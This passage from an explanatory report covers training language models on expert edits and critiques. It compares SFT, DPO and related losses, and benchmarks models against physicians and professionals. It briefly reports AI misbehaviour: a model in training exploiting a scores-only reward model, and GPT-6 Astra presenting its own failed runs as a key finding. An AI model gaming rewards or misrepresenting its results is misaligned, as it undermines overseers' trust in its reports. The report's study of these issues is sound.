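Experts can also explain in words what should change. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) collected 3,853 such critiques from 411 finance professionals, who spent under five minutes on each. The professionals saw three AI-written briefs on a company, voted for the best and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. A language model then rewrote the briefs twice, once guided by the comments and once only by the votes.

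In a blind test with 100 other professionals, both kinds of rewrite scored significantly better than the brief that had won the original vote. Most of the gain came from briefs that started out weak. The two kinds scored about the same overall, but comments led to more finance-specific improvements, while votes were better for removing irrelevant material.

It is somewhat surprising that the comments didn't help more, but suggestions for improvement averaged only 12 words, and nearly a tenth were blank. Many were requests for headings, summaries or tables, which a model can add without knowing anything about finance. Ling and colleagues recruited people for their experience with business briefs, not for deep expertise in accounting, and cared about usefulness as well as technical correctness. A rewritten brief could therefore please the reviewers and still contain a wrong revenue figure.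 The project produced reference answers for testing AI systems and didn't train a model on them.

The participants' fees came to about $6,000, or $12 for each of the 520 questions, because seven to ten people reviewed most of them. One person's comments are cheap, but a developer who wants a consensus has to pay several people. The cost per question was higher than the $4 for one writer's edit of a paragraph, although the briefs were longer and would have taken a person far more time to research.

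Comments were far more useful than verdicts in a study of reinforcement learning. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt a task, receive a written comment and try again. Users won't normally supply comments, so the aim was to improve the first attempt. The method therefore trains the model to give the second answer to the original prompt, without the comment, and maximises

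(reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts) × log π(second attempt | original prompt)

If 20% of first attempts are correct, a correct second attempt gets a weight of +0.8 and a wrong one gets −0.2. Supervised fine-tuning on only the correct second attempts, which amounts to weighting correct ones 1 and wrong ones 0, worked less well.

On a set of logic puzzles, the method raised the share solved at the first attempt from 6% to 80%, compared with 37% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, the gap was much smaller, at 55% against 53%. The method did much worse when the researchers replaced the comments with only a statement of whether the answer was correct. Rewarding the model for good second attempts wasn't enough either, because the model learned to use comments without writing better first answers.

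Song and colleagues got their comments from a model almost 30 times larger than the one they trained, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. A human expert's comments could add knowledge too, but would be slower to collect and probably less consistent.

Another option is to use comments to train a reward model. Ye and Benton (2026) did this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, with strong Claude models standing in for human experts. With a tenth as many expert reviews, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, learned to write research plans as well as it did when the "expert" scored every attempt. In the story-writing experiment, a reward model trained only on the scores was much less robust than one trained on the full written feedback, and the model in training soon learned to exploit the scores-only version. Even a tenth of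 the reviews was on the order of 10,000, which would take a human expert more than 800 hours at five minutes each.

### When the model doesn't know the answer

A mark with no explanation can be enough if the model already has the knowledge to fix the fault. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a mathematical solution without correcting it, with remarks like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". People had labelled the faulty steps for an earlier dataset. Training on the resulting rewrites raised the model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

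The model can also misuse a comment, or the comment can be wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, reports that early work trained on the rewrite alone, while some later methods keep the comment in the training prompt so that the model learns to turn criticism into a correction. A model trained this way may also learn to follow mistaken criticism.

Jin and colleagues used comments from ordinary users. When they discarded poor rewrites and low-quality examples, training improved the model's win rate by 23.4 points in their main evaluation, compared with 2.5 points without the filter. The users' comments explain only part of the improvement. The original model beat ChatGPT's answers 32.5% of the time, according to an AI judge. This rose to 46.3% after training on answers that the model had regenerated without seeing any feedback, and to 52.0% after training on rewrites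 guided by the comments.

For the paracetamol draft, leaving the rewriting to the model would save the pharmacist little time. Typing "4" takes no longer than highlighting the "8". If the model can't supply the fact that people under 50 kg may need a lower dose, the pharmacist has to state it in a comment, and has then done most of the writing. Leaving the rewriting to the model saves more time when the fault is easy to describe but slow to fix, such as when a long answer is badly organised or too technical for a patient. The model's rewrite will also be closer to its own style than the pharmacist's would be, which should make it easier for the model to learn from.

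Someone still has to check the rewrite. While fixing the dose, the model might change the four-hour interval, which was correct. The program that CH-Wang and colleagues used would detect a second edit if it was large enough, but it couldn't check whether the new dose was right. A pharmacist could, but the 455 seconds that the study's annotators spent on each pair of answers didn't include reading the rewrites.

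## Should a corrected answer be imitated or paired with the draft it replaced?

CH-Wang and colleagues got much better results from pairing a model's rewrites with its drafts than from imitating the rewrites, but an expert's correction can contain text that the model would almost never write. Preference training widens the gap in probability between a good answer and a bad one, but it doesn't reliably make the model likely to write the good one. In most experiments, combining imitation (SFT) with preference training worked best, often with SFT first.

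### Three signals from one edit

Misra and colleagues point out that an edit gives a developer three training signals: a target for SFT, a preference pair for DPO, and the amount of editing. The developer can use the amount of editing as a penalty in reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to write answers that need less editing.

To measure the cost, a program counts the tokens the editor inserted, deleted or replaced and divides by the length of the draft. The pharmacist replaced one of the paracetamol draft's 60 tokens and added 12, so the cost is 13/60, or 0.22. The developer then trains a second model to predict the cost of any draft, by minimising

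Σ (predicted cost − actual cost)²

and rewards the assistant for answers with a low predicted cost. The cost is a crude measure of quality. The overdose accounts for one of the pharmacist's 13 token changes and the liver warning for the other 12, so the cost treats the missing warning as 12 times as serious.

A draft that the expert leaves unchanged is useful for SFT and gives the cost model an example with a cost of zero. It can't form a preference pair, because the two answers would be identical.

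### When editors fix only part of a draft

Editors often stop before an answer is as good as it could be. Suppose none of the drafts includes the liver warning, and the pharmacist always corrects the dose but adds the warning only 30% of the time. A model that imitates the revised answers perfectly will also give the warning 30% of the time, even if it is trained on more edits of the same kind.

Misra and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let γ be the smallest chance that the editor turns a draft into the ideal answer, whatever the draft's faults. Let D be the distance, from 0 to 1, between the answers the model gives now and the ideal ones. After SFT, the model's excess cost (roughly, how much more editing its answers need than an ideal model's) is at most

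ε + constant × (1 − γ) × D

Here ε is the error from limited data. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of edits n grows, but the other term stays constant.

Further rounds of editing can remove the remaining error. If the pharmacist edits the retrained model's answers, 30% already have the warning, and the pharmacist adds it to 30% of the rest. The next model therefore gives the warning 51% of the time, and the one after that 66%. Misra and colleagues prove that repeated rounds approach ideal behaviour, but with γ at 30%, the schedule in their proof needs about twice as many edits in each round as in the one before.

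Preference training can avoid the problem without more rounds. Whenever the draft and the revision differ over the warning, the version with the warning is the better one, so the model can learn to include it more often than the pharmacist did. In the theory, DPO can bring the excess cost down to any target ε, given at least

n = constant × C / ε²

edits. C measures how well the data cover the answers that the model might give after training. Suppose no draft or revision ever recommends a syrup instead of tablets. The data then can't show whether such an answer is better or worse, and DPO might make it more common by accident. C is large when training can move the model a long way into answers like this.

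Learning from how much editing each draft needed works well if that amount is simple to predict and the model already gives the ideal answer fairly often. When there is one ideal answer, the number of edited drafts required for training grows with 1 divided by the probability that the model gives that answer. This quantity is a million for an answer the model gives once in a million attempts, so the method has much the same weakness as filtering the model's own drafts.

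The results for SFT and DPO depend on a strong assumption about editors. For any two answers y and y′, it requires

chance of editing y into y′ / chance of editing y′ into y = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

where π\* is the ideal model. If the ideal model gives the 4-gram answer 50 times the probability of the 8-gram one, the editor must change "8" to "4" 50 times as often as "4" to "8". Real editors are unlikely to follow such an exact rule. The ideal model is also the one with the lowest editing cost, after a penalty for moving away from the original model. It is therefore not necessarily the safest model, since a dangerous dose may take only one token to fix.

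### An experiment with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO with a language model in place of human editors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries and emails, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, edited them to suit hidden preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The preferences depended on the type of source text, and the Llama model had to infer them from the edits. Thorough editors applied every preference, while partial editors applied a random selection each time. The training sets contained 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of editor.

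The researchers then measured how much a thorough editor changed the trained models' answers to 200 new prompts. A score above 1 means the editor made more word changes than the draft had words.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
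| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, SFT did worse when it trained on partial edits. On summaries, it lost nearly all its benefit.

The results give less support to the idea that DPO is better when editors are partial. DPO beat SFT on emails with both kinds of editor, so the editors' thoroughness can't explain its lead there. On summaries with partial editors, DPO led by 0.10, but the SFT score varied by about 0.19 between training runs. When the researchers used a different model as the editor in the final test, DPO's lead shrank to 0.01 (0.77 for SFT and 0.78 for DPO).

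Adding the two losses worked far better than either alone on summaries. On emails, the combination only matched DPO when editors were thorough, and it was no better than the untrained model when they were partial. Misra and colleagues suggest they may have chosen the wrong balance between the losses, which they set by checking how well each model predicted held-out edits. With the other model as editor, the combination was clearly the best method for emails when editors were thorough (0.24, against 0.30 for DPO), but DPO still did better when they were partial.

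A developer who doesn't know which method suits the users can train several models and choose between them during use. Misra and colleagues tried this with a simple algorithm that tests each model on incoming requests and increasingly favours the one whose answers need the least editing. In all four settings, it came close to the best option without being the best.

Cutting off repetitive answers also improved the scores for DPO and the combined loss. Models trained with either method tended to repeat the same text until they reached the limit of 1,000 tokens, so the researchers cut off any answer, from any method, once it began repeating 200 characters. Even with this rule, DPO on thoroughly edited summaries left the model worse than it was before training.

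All the editors in this experiment were simulated, and they applied stylistic preferences, which are easier to infer from many examples than a missing medical fact. The researchers didn't test learning from the cost because it was hard to implement.

### Corrected translations

Berger and colleagues compared the methods on corrections by human editors. They had 7,000 German translations of English Wikipedia text and 9,290 Russian translations of Microsoft's software texts, each with its human post-edit. For preference training they used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with the loss

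[r(revised response) − r(draft) − 1/(2β)]²

where r is again the change in an answer's log probability since training began. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so it has no natural stopping point when the editor always prefers the correction. IPO aims for a fixed gap of 1/(2β).

These are scores from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic judge of translation quality, where higher is better:

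| Translations | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translations the editors corrected | 94.5 | 91.4 |
| Editors' corrections | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Model before fine-tuning | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| After SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| After IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| After SFT and IPO losses added together | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| After SFT, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| After SFT, then both losses together | 97.6 | 94.8 |

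SFT followed by the combined loss scored best in both languages. Its lead over every other method was statistically significant in Russian, but in German the scores in the last three rows were too close to tell apart.

IPO alone failed in Russian because the model couldn't yet do the task. Before fine-tuning, it often translated the instructions into Russian instead of the source text. IPO taught it to rank a good translation above a slightly worse one, but both remained unlikely compared with its actual output. In German the model was already competent, and IPO alone did about as well as SFT. A developer with a capable modern assistant is usually closer to the German case, except on specialist questions where the assistant rarely produces anything acceptable.

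In the Russian data, editors had also left 57% of the translations unchanged, so preference training had only about 4,000 usable pairs, while SFT could use all 9,290 examples.

Even the best training only modestly changed how the model ranked individual translations. Before fine-tuning, the German model gave the correction a higher average probability per token than the faulty draft in 58% of test cases. This rose to 62% after SFT and to about 70% after SFT followed by IPO.

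The study has two weaknesses as a guide to training assistants. First, it uses automatic scores, which may not measure what editors care about, and several trained models scored higher than the human corrections. The researchers also used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training. Second, the drafts came from other translation systems. Training a model to avoid another system's mistakes is probably less useful than training it to avoid its own, so a developer who collects corrections of the assistant's own drafts might see a larger gain from pairs.

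### SFT and DPO on clinical tasks

The results in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also favour SFT followed by preference training, although the study used no edited drafts. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on medical tasks with SFT, then trained the best SFT model further with DPO. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

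| Task | Before training | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary tract infections (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Answering medical board exam questions | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Summarising hospital notes (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| Deciding who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Deciding whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

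SFT was enough for the infection task, which followed a simple written rule. DPO significantly improved performance on the other tasks. Results for the other model, Mistral 7B, were similar, except that DPO didn't help it recognise urgent messages. DPO took two to four times as much computing time as SFT, but with fewer than 5,000 training examples, the extra computing costs little compared with doctors' fees.

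The rejected answers in this study were much cruder than the drafts that experts correct. For the exam questions, they were wrong options picked at random from the original multiple-choice lists. For the summaries, the preferred answers came from GPT-4 and the rejected ones from a weaker model, Llama 2. GPT-4 also graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect a bias toward its own style. Savage and colleagues suggest that wrong examples help a model recognise complex patterns, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation, or whether DPO would work as well on pairs that differ by only a few words.

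### Why DPO can fail on nearly identical answers

Pairing a lightly edited draft with its correction gives a preference pair in which most of the differences matter. *DCRM* (2025) proposes measuring a pair's quality by dividing the useful difference between the answers by their total difference, so a correction that changes only the faulty words would score very high. But DPO can work poorly on such pairs, and can even make the corrected answer less likely.

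The paracetamol example shows one way this can happen. The same 18 tokens follow the "8" in the draft and the "4" in the revision. DPO pushes their probability up after "4" and down after "8". The model's internal state is almost the same in both cases, so the two pushes interfere. Suppose the model gives "grams" a probability of 99% after "4" and 98% after "8". The push on a token with probability p is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.01 after "4" and 0.02 after "8", so the downward push is twice as strong. "Grams" could then become less likely in both answers.

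When both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that these can include answers that appear nowhere in the training data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows mathematically that, in a very simple model that ignores word order, DPO moves probability towards strings made up only of the tokens that most distinguish the better answer from the worse one. If the pharmacist had changed only the dose, that string would be "4 4 4 4" and so on. Real language models take word order into account, but the result may help explain why the DPO models in the experiment by Misra and colleagues so often got stuck repeating text.

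Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the effect can reverse a model's answer. They trained models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely. The two words have similar internal representations, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowered the probability of "No".

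The same thing happened in a more realistic test. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%.

They also derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem. The model represents each step of an answer as a list of numbers, called a vector. If S⁺ is the sum of these vectors for the better answer and S⁻ the sum for the worse one, the score is

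S⁺ · S⁻ − |S⁺|²

A higher score means a greater risk that the better answer loses probability. The vectors of different answers usually point in broadly similar directions, so the score tends to be high when the rejected answer is the longer one. Edits that only delete text may therefore be riskier than edits that add to it. The pharmacist's revision is longer than the draft, which should lower the risk.

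The number of changed words didn't predict the problem in these experiments. But the datasets paired separately written answers, and few of those pairs can have been as similar as a draft and a light correction. Plain DPO can also work well on light corrections, as it did on the corrected image descriptions in the RLHF-V experiments.

### Losses that keep the corrected answer likely

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss to the preference loss, as both Misra et al. and Berger et al. did. In the refusal experiment, adding the SFT loss prevented the fall in refusals, but Razin et al. got more refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted risk scores. Their method discards 95% of the data, which is practical for model-written answers but too wasteful for a pharmacist's corrections.

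DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty that applies only when the better answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. Its loss is

−log σ(β × [r(revised response) − r(draft) − λ × max(0, −r(revised response))])

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose training has lowered the log probability of the revised response by 2 and that of the draft by 10. Ordinary DPO treats this as a healthy gap of 8. With λ at 5, the penalty is 10, the gap becomes −2, and training has to restore the revised response. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, DPO-Positive does better than standard DPO particularly when the two answers differ by only a few edits.

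D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, introduced a family of losses called APO. One version, APO-zero, minimises

−σ(β × r(revised response)) + σ(β × r(draft))

The loss has a separate term for each answer, and it always rewards making the revised answer more likely and the draft less likely. Another version, APO-down, lowers the likelihood of both and is meant for models that already write better answers than the preferred ones.

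To test these losses, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to about 32,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For comparison, they also built pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer from scratch, and pairs in which it chose between two of Llama's own answers. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions:

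| Source of the better answer | SFT | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of Llama's answer | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 |
| New answer by GPT-4 Turbo | 2.45 / 5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
| Better of two answers by Llama | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 |

When the better answer was a revision, training on both versions with APO-zero, a preference-training method, worked best. When GPT-4 Turbo had written a new answer, imitation worked best and preference training made the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that two separately written answers differ in many irrelevant ways, and that preference training teaches the model all of those differences. If this carries over to human experts, a developer should pair an edited draft with its original, but train the model to imitate an answer the expert wrote from scratch.

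DPO was weak on revisions in only one version of the benchmark, so the test doesn't show that it reliably fails on them. Each score is also the best of 18 measured during training, which inflates the scores of methods with erratic results. The "small" improvements by GPT-4 Turbo were larger than many expert corrections. On average, a draft and its revision shared only 43% of their distinct tokens.

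Meta combined several of these ideas when it trained its Llama 3 models in 2024. Annotators compared answers from two different models and recorded how much better the winner was. They could then improve the winner by editing it or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three answers, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that Meta's process seems to have aimed for large rather than minimal differences in quality.

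Meta trained Llama 3 with SFT and then with DPO, adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss with a weight of 0.2 to keep the better answers likely. It also left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, out of the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the better and the worse answer, so DPO would train the model to make them more and less likely at the same time. Meta suspected that this conflict made models repeat themselves or stop abruptly.

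### Corrections that rely on facts the model never had

A correction can be accurate and still be a bad example to learn from. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians edited notes that an AI product had drafted from recorded appointments. They estimate that more than 45% of 30,000 edited notes contained at least one clinical change that the model's input didn't support. For instance, a doctor might add a new test result or something a colleague had said in the corridor.

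The liver warning in the paracetamol example was also absent from the draft, but it is true for every patient, so a model can learn it and reuse it. A blood test result applies to only one patient, so a model trained on many such additions can't learn the results and may learn to make up plausible ones.

Jeong and colleagues tested this with summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. Three small models drafted the summaries from each patient's earlier notes, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the content and style of summaries that clinicians had written. SFT on the edited versions made the models cover more of what clinicians considered important, but also made them less faithful to the patient's notes. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point accuracy scale.

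The researchers then had GPT-5.5 examine each change and undo the unsupported ones before training. This largely preserved the models' accuracy and kept much of the improvement in coverage. Nurse practitioners compared summaries from before and after training for ten patients. They found the original model's summaries more faithful for eight of the ten when training used the raw edits, but found the new summaries at least as faithful for nine when it used the filtered edits. GPT-5.5's labels matched clinicians' judgments only about 78% of the time for one model's drafts.

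The researchers also tried removing changes that seemed to reflect a clinician's personal style. This made two of the three models more faithful to the notes but reduced the gain in coverage, so some changes labelled as personal were probably useful to other clinicians too.

Jeong and colleagues tested only SFT, but pairing the edited note with the draft probably wouldn't solve the problem. The note with the unsupported test result would still be the preferred one, and that result would be one of the few differences the model could learn from. Preference training could therefore encourage the model to invent details even more strongly than imitation does. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the model the same records the expert sees, or by asking the expert to flag any change that relies on outside information.

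## What happens when the model writes better than the expert?

A correction is worth imitating only if it is better than what the model would have written. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the reference answer even when the model's own answer is better, so it can lower a good model to the level of a weaker expert. An expert who writes less well than the model can still find faults in its answers and set standards for them.

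### Why imitation has a ceiling

Suppose a newer model answers the paracetamol question with the correct dose, the liver warning and a sentence saying that people under 50 kg may need a lower dose. The reference answer is the pharmacist's revised response, which ends after the liver warning. At that point, the model assigns 80% probability to continuing with the sentence about weight and 20% to the end token. The end token is the target, so it adds −log 0.2, or 1.6, to the SFT loss. The corrected "4" added the same amount in the earlier example because the older model had also assigned it 20%. Training therefore pushes the newer model to drop a useful warning as strongly as it pushed the older one to stop recommending an overdose.

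If SFT succeeded completely, the model's answers would on average be as good as the reference answers, however good the model was at the start. In practice, a small dataset moves a strong model only part of the way. This shift toward the reference answers is probably part of the reason human-written solutions made Llama-3 worse at mathematics in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

A model that imitates experts can be somewhat more reliable than they are. Suppose 70% of pharmacists include the liver warning. A model that imitates them perfectly also includes it 70% of the time if the software samples from the model's probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable continuation instead, the warning appears every time. But this only removes mistakes that a minority of experts make. If most pharmacists forget the warning about weight, the model will always leave it out.

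Preference training isn't limited by how well the expert writes, because it only requires a judgment about which of two answers is better. But a wrong label does more harm. If the pharmacist deletes the sentence about weight as clutter and the developer marks the shortened answer as preferred over the draft, DPO trains the model directly against the draft, which was the better answer.

### References that models have already beaten

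On some tasks, models surpassed the human-written reference answers years ago. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references, but those were the posters' own summaries and so fairly easy to beat. Translation is a more serious case because translators write the references. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) found that many supposedly "gold" translations were worse than the models' own, although automatic scoring models did the judging.

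Even text that experts have corrected can be a poor training target. ACI-BENCH, a public dataset, pairs 207 written conversations between doctors and patients with clinical notes that software drafted and experts revised. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the notes varied too much in format, style and quality to serve as a standard. They kept the conversations, agreed on a note format with a panel of physicians, and used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write new reference notes. This doesn't show that Gemini had better clinical judgment than the experts who revised the original notes, since they may simply not have shared a format.

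The researchers used Gemini's notes to train a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, first with SFT and then with DPO. In each DPO pair, Gemini's note was the better answer and the model's own latest note was the worse one. In the part of the note on the patient's symptoms and history, word overlap with Gemini's notes, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.36 before training to 0.29 after SFT, then rose to 0.48 after DPO. The method assumes that Gemini's note is always better, which the researchers checked by hand in every round. It would fail once the model's notes were as good as Gemini's, because about half of the labels would then be wrong.

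The last stage used the model's own notes. Three physicians read three notes for each conversation, picked the best and the worst, and corrected the best one where necessary. The same physicians then wrote notes from scratch for 40 new conversations, and four other physicians rated these blind alongside the model's. In the section on diagnosis and treatment, the model's notes scored the same as the physicians' notes, even though the model had never imitated a note they wrote from scratch. The model is old and small, so this result is better evidence about the method than about what current assistants can do.

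### Physicians and models on the same questions

OpenAI released a test called HealthBench Professional in April 2026, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical work. The test covers consultations, documentation and medical research. The company had physicians answer the same questions with internet access and no time limit. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives the scores:

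| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

On these numbers, imitating the physicians perfectly would have lowered GPT-5.4's score by 4.4 points. The clinicians' workspace raised it by almost 11 points, so the setting mattered more than the model's lead over the physicians.

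OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, which is an obvious conflict of interest. However, the choice of questions probably worked against the models. About a third came from doctors who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The scoring can still put doctors at a disadvantage, because a checklist can give credit for details that a busy doctor would sensibly leave out. A doctor who can't answer yet may also reply with a single question, which can be the right response but meet few of the criteria.

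Before the launch, doctors tested the product in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. At that rate, an expert who reviewed responses at random would read about 250 for each one that needed correcting. The figure comes from OpenAI itself and reflects only the faults the doctors noticed.

Newer models do better, but their scores vary by medical category. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) reports HealthBench Professional scores for ten models current in autumn 2026. The median score was 66.8 for questions about the urinary system and 42.2 for illnesses that affect several body systems at once. GPT-6 Astra also scored lowest on multisystem illness, but its 55.4 was still above the physicians' overall score in April. No physician scores exist for the separate categories, so a low model score in one category doesn't show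 that a doctor would do better there.

The median pass rate also varied by type of criterion. It was lowest for gathering information and asking for clarification (66.1%) and highest for adapting to the user's circumstances and resources (79.7%). For medical accuracy it was 72.4%, so the models still failed more than a quarter of the accuracy criteria on hard medical questions. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the best models' remaining weak spots are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. That may be true of ordinary use, but the accuracy results suggest it isn't true of these questions.

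### Where experts still have something to correct

Longer pieces of work are harder for models than single answers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). On every task, the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

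The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, although it had many examples to copy. But Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

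Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

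The Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web development. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. Professionals were still well ahead on most of the projects, though later models have probably done better.

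These results are compatible with the physicians' low score. HealthBench Professional compares written answers to questions, while Epoch's tasks and the freelance projects require a finished product, which one bad decision can spoil. So experts can probably add least to self-contained explanations, which models already write well, and most to work that involves many steps, missing information or a choice about what matters.

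### Correcting only what is wrong

When a draft is mostly better than the expert would write, the simplest remedy is for the expert to change as little as possible. The expert's skill then limits only the words they change. If the newer paracetamol answer were right except for the interval between doses, the pharmacist could correct the interval and leave the sentence about weight alone.

Results on PhysicianBench, a test in which models work with electronic patient records, suggest that experts may have little to fix. *InclusionMed* breaks the test's 100 cases into 670 checkpoints, which cover retrieving data, clinical reasoning, actions such as placing orders, and documentation. Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the checkpoints but only 62% of the cases. It failed 62 checkpoints, so the 38 failed cases had an average of at most 1.6 failed checkpoints each. An expert who rewrote one of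 these cases from scratch would replace a lot of sound work.

Across all ten models, the median failure rate was 4.9% for retrieving data, 12.8% for clinical reasoning, 14.6% for documentation and 17.4% for carrying out actions. A reviewer with limited time might start with the actions, but checking them requires seeing what the model did, and someone who edits a chatbot's answer usually sees only the text.

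### Criteria and references for grading

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain and leave the writing to the model. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes using physician-written criteria to assess accuracy, safety, communication and other qualities. A simple way to turn such criteria into a score is

score = sum of the weights of the criteria that apply to the answer / sum of the positive weights

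The pharmacist might write these five:

| Criterion | Weight | Original draft | Revised response | Newer model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the dose to 4 grams in 24 hours | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advises waiting at least four hours between doses | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warns people with liver disease | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions a lower dose for people under 50 kg | 2 | No | No | Yes |
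| Allows a dangerous dose | −10 | Yes | No | No |
| **Score** | | **−0.67** | **0.83** | **1.00** |

SFT on the revised response would pull the newer model's score from 1.00 towards 0.83. Reinforcement learning on the score would instead push it up. If the model's answers average 0.83, the same as the pharmacist's, an answer that scores 1.00 is 0.17 above the average, so training makes it more likely. The pharmacist could add the criterion for the weight warning after seeing the model mention it, even without having thought of it when writing the revised response.

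A model can also draft the criteria from an expert's reference answer. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a test of how well models help doctors with patients and their records, a language model receives a clinical question, the relevant records and a reference answer, then writes three to six yes-or-no criteria for a judge. At least one must concern reasoning or a recommendation, and for safety-critical decisions one must check that a dangerous recommendation is absent. The model is also instructed to verify the reference answer's conclusions before using them and, if a conclusion is debatable, to write a criterion that tests the reasoning instead. Unlike SFT, this gives some protection to an answer that is better than a mistaken reference.

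An answer gets no credit for an excellent explanation that no criterion covers, and a model can collect points by mentioning everything, which is one reason to adjust scores for length, as *InclusionMed* does. An answer with a fatal fault can also get a high average score. Hong and colleagues warn that a model may reach 65% by passing the easier items, so a developer might give no reward to an answer that fails a critical one.

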